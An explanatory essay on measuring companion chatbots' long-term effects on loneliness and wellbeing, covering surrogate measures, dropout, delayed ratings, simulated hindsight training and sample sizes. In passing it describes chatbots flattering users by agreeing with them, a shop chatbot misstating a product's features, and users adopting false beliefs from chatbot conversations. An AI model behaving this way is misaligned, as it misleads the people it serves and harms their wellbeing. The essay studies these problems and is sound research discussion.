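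Dropout might also explain part of what Hwang and colleagues found. Their participants, all existing users of Replika or Character.AI, talked once a week to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that remembered earlier sessions. By the third week, their opinions of it had moved towards their opinions of their own companion chatbots. Perhaps people relate to any chatbot that remembers them in the way they already relate to their companion. But 26 of the 110 participants left before the fourth session, and those who never warmed to the new chatbot had the least reason to stay.

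Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same people depending on how they measure loneliness. Folk and Dunn found that more chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question, but didn't predict lower scores later on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected by the broader measure still turned to chatbots more. That measure is more stable, so it may be slow to show a real change, while answers to a single question may reflect a bad week. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

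By the time a long study appears, the chatbot in it is often out of date. De Freitas and colleagues ran their week of conversations in April 2024 on a version of GPT-4. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five months after the first version of their paper came out. Zhang and colleagues collected answers between September 2024 and May 2026 but had no information about how Character.AI changed its models or rules during that time, so a participant's two surveys may describe quite different chatbots. Results like these can still show which kinds of use deserve attention, but they are a poor basis for saying how lonely a current model makes people.

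### When an early measure is enough

A developer who can't wait a year needs something to measure in the first week. A surrogate measure can replace the later outcome in a comparison of chatbots if, once the early measure is known, knowing which chatbot the person used tells us nothing more about the outcome. If $Z$ is the chatbot, $S$ the early measure and $Y$ the later outcome, the condition is

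$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The early measure also has to be related to the outcome, since otherwise it predicts nothing.

Take a warm chatbot and a candid one, with users assigned at random. After a week, 80% of the warm chatbot's users are satisfied, compared with 60% of the candid one's. The outcome is whether people are doing well six months later. The table gives two invented cases with the same satisfaction figures:

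| Case | Chatbot | Satisfied after a week | Satisfied users who do well later | Dissatisfied users who do well later | All users who do well later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | Warm | 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| | Candid | 60% | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Condition fails | Warm | 80% | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| | Candid | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |

When the condition holds, a satisfied user has a 60% chance of doing well with either chatbot, and an unsatisfied user has a 30% chance. The share of satisfied users is 20 percentage points higher with the warm chatbot, so the share who do well is 6 points higher (0.2 × 0.3), and the developer could have chosen the better chatbot after a week.

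When the condition fails, satisfied users of the warm chatbot do worse than satisfied users of the candid one, perhaps because the warm chatbot satisfies people by agreeing with them. The developer who relies on satisfaction still chooses the warm chatbot, and 16 percentage points fewer of its users do well.

Satisfied users do better with each chatbot, and also when the developer combines the two equal groups (49% to 33%), so checking for this correlation wouldn't reveal the problem. Many evaluators would take it as proof that satisfaction is a valid measure. Satisfaction does help predict which users will do well, but not which chatbot is better for them.

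Daily minutes of use could mislead a developer in the same way if treated as an early warning of loneliness. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who talked more were lonelier at the end. But the expressive voice added 1.8 minutes a day compared with text, and the later version of the paper reports no significant difference in loneliness. Minutes may only identify people who were becoming lonely anyway, or the effect may have been too small to detect. If the first version's coefficient of 0.03 points is read as per minute, 1.8 minutes would add only about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

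To test a surrogate properly, researchers have to randomly assign people to chatbots, record both the early measure and the later outcome, and check whether the assigned chatbot still predicts the outcome after adjusting for the early measure. A small study will often find no significant remaining difference because it has too few participants to detect one. People's early reactions aren't randomly assigned, so another factor, such as a supportive family, could distort the test by affecting both the reaction and the outcome.

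A surrogate that works for two chatbots can also fail for the next one. Suppose that, with either chatbot, users who ring friends more often in the first week are doing better after six months. A developer then trains a new chatbot to end every conversation with "Why not ring a friend?" Users may make more calls without benefiting much, because they are now ringing to please the chatbot or to stop it asking.

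### Ten sessions with one chatbot

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, studied which early impressions carry over into later conversations. In ten daily sessions of about five minutes each, 24 university students talked to a voice chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. After each session, they rated on a seven-point scale how familiar the chatbot felt, how comfortable they were telling it personal things, how well it seemed to remember and understand them, how good the conversation was, and how much they enjoyed it.

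Within a session, conversation quality had the strongest link with enjoyment. A student who rated quality one point higher than usual rated enjoyment about 0.43 points higher, after adjustment for the other ratings. But quality in one session did not clearly predict anything in the next, so a developer who judged this chatbot by the quality of one conversation would learn little about the following day.

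Memory had the opposite pattern. It had almost no direct link with enjoyment in the same session, but students who felt remembered were more comfortable disclosing things the next day, by 0.165 points for each extra point on memory. Each extra point of comfort went with 0.497 points more enjoyment of that next session, so the effect of memory through comfort was 0.082 points (0.165 × 0.497). Once Sumida and colleagues took comfort into account, the remaining link between memory and the next day's enjoyment was only 0.005 points.

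This resembles the surrogate condition, with comfort as the early measure. If all of memory's influence passes through comfort, an evaluator who knows how comfortable a student is gains nothing by also knowing how well the chatbot seemed to remember. But students rated comfort and enjoyment on the same questionnaire, so comfort wasn't an early measure. They also all used the same chatbot, and nobody randomly assigned its memory to be good or bad. With 24 people, Sumida and colleagues can't rule out a modest direct effect of memory or a modest carry-over of conversation quality.

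The average pattern also leaves out sudden changes. One student reported that the chatbot had forgotten their cat's name and repeated its questions. After that, the student gave up on building a relationship with it and treated the sessions as English practice. A rater would probably have marked those replies down slightly for repetition, but could not have known how much they changed the student's later sessions.

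### Ratings after the consequences

If early reactions are unreliable, a developer can ask for the rating later. A user who asked whether to confront her brother could say at the time whether the advice seemed good, and three weeks later whether she was glad she took it. In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues recommend follow-ups of this kind days or weeks after a conversation, for users who agree to them. They suggest combining established questionnaires about life satisfaction with questions about the particular decision.

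A delayed rating reflects information that no one had during the conversation, such as how the brother reacted. It also reflects luck, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. Randomly assigning thousands of users to chatbots averages out the luck, but not the users' mistaken beliefs. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, people who had adopted false beliefs kept approving of the conversations that led to them. Asking these people again after a month would help only if they had learned the truth by then.

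The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 20% of users regret following a chatbot's advice, and 10% of them answer the follow-up, compared with 30% of everyone else. Only 7.7% of the answers will express regret. If response rates differ in the same way for every chatbot, the developer can still rank them correctly. But if users of one chatbot like it so much that they avoid criticizing it, the ranking may be wrong too.

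Simulation can remove the delay. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues show evaluators a simulation of what happens after the advice, then collect their ratings and use them to train the chatbot. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. A rater who sees only the conversation may like the answer, but one who also sees the customer find the feature missing will not. Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, chatbots trained this way were more useful to users than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

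Simulated hindsight should work best when the consequences follow from known facts, as with the television, where the simulator can look up what the product does. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop through many stages. For the woman in the earlier example, the simulator would have to predict whether her sister keeps ringing, how her partner responds and what she thinks of it months later. If the simulator assumes that reassurance helps people, the evaluator will see reassurance helping and reward more of it. A simulated outcome is also a surrogate measure, so someone still has to check it against what happened to real people.

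One way to do that is to follow a small number of people for much longer. Small groups are good for finding out what to measure, as with the student and the cat. They are less good at comparing chatbots. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual threshold, each chatbot needs roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

users. A large difference of 0.5 standard deviations needs about 63 people per chatbot. One of 0.1, which is about the size of the gap in emotional health between the two conversation subjects in Kirk and colleagues' trial, needs about 1,570. If as many people dropped out as in the Character.AI study, the researchers would have to start with more than 4,200 per chatbot. Adjusting for how people felt at the start can reduce these numbers a good deal, but not to a few dozen.

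### The case for tracking later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a person who may not be interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the obvious.

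They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The second uses a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by their actual results, such as how much the user regrets a decision. The first two stand in for those results, so they depend on someone having already collected data on them. Anderson and colleagues make this point about the cheapest signal, which they want researchers to validate against outcomes that matter.

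Cost is probably the weakest objection to collecting those data. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, or about $9,100 in total for a year-long study. A randomised trial with daily conversations would cost far more, but still little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Privacy is a more serious concern. To connect a conversation in March with a regret in June, a company has to keep a record of who said what, often about the most sensitive parts of people's lives. Critics also worry that follow-ups would be noisy and biased and would give companies an excuse for surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be optional and collect as little as possible, and that companies already train on engagement, which can affect users' lives without anyone checking how. This is a fair answer to the surveillance concern,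 but making follow-ups optional worsens the bias. People who volunteer for a wellbeing mode and agree to follow-ups are probably more reflective than average, and those who most need follow-up may be the least likely to sign up.

A company that waits for a six-month follow-up before each release can't release more than two models a year unless it tests several at once. If it releases first and follows up afterwards, it finds out about any harm only after users have suffered it. It could give each new model to a few thousand volunteers and release it more widely if the early measures look good, while it keeps following the volunteers. The later results would arrive too late to affect that decision, but they would show whether the early measures had predicted them correctly, and so how far to trust those measures for the next model.
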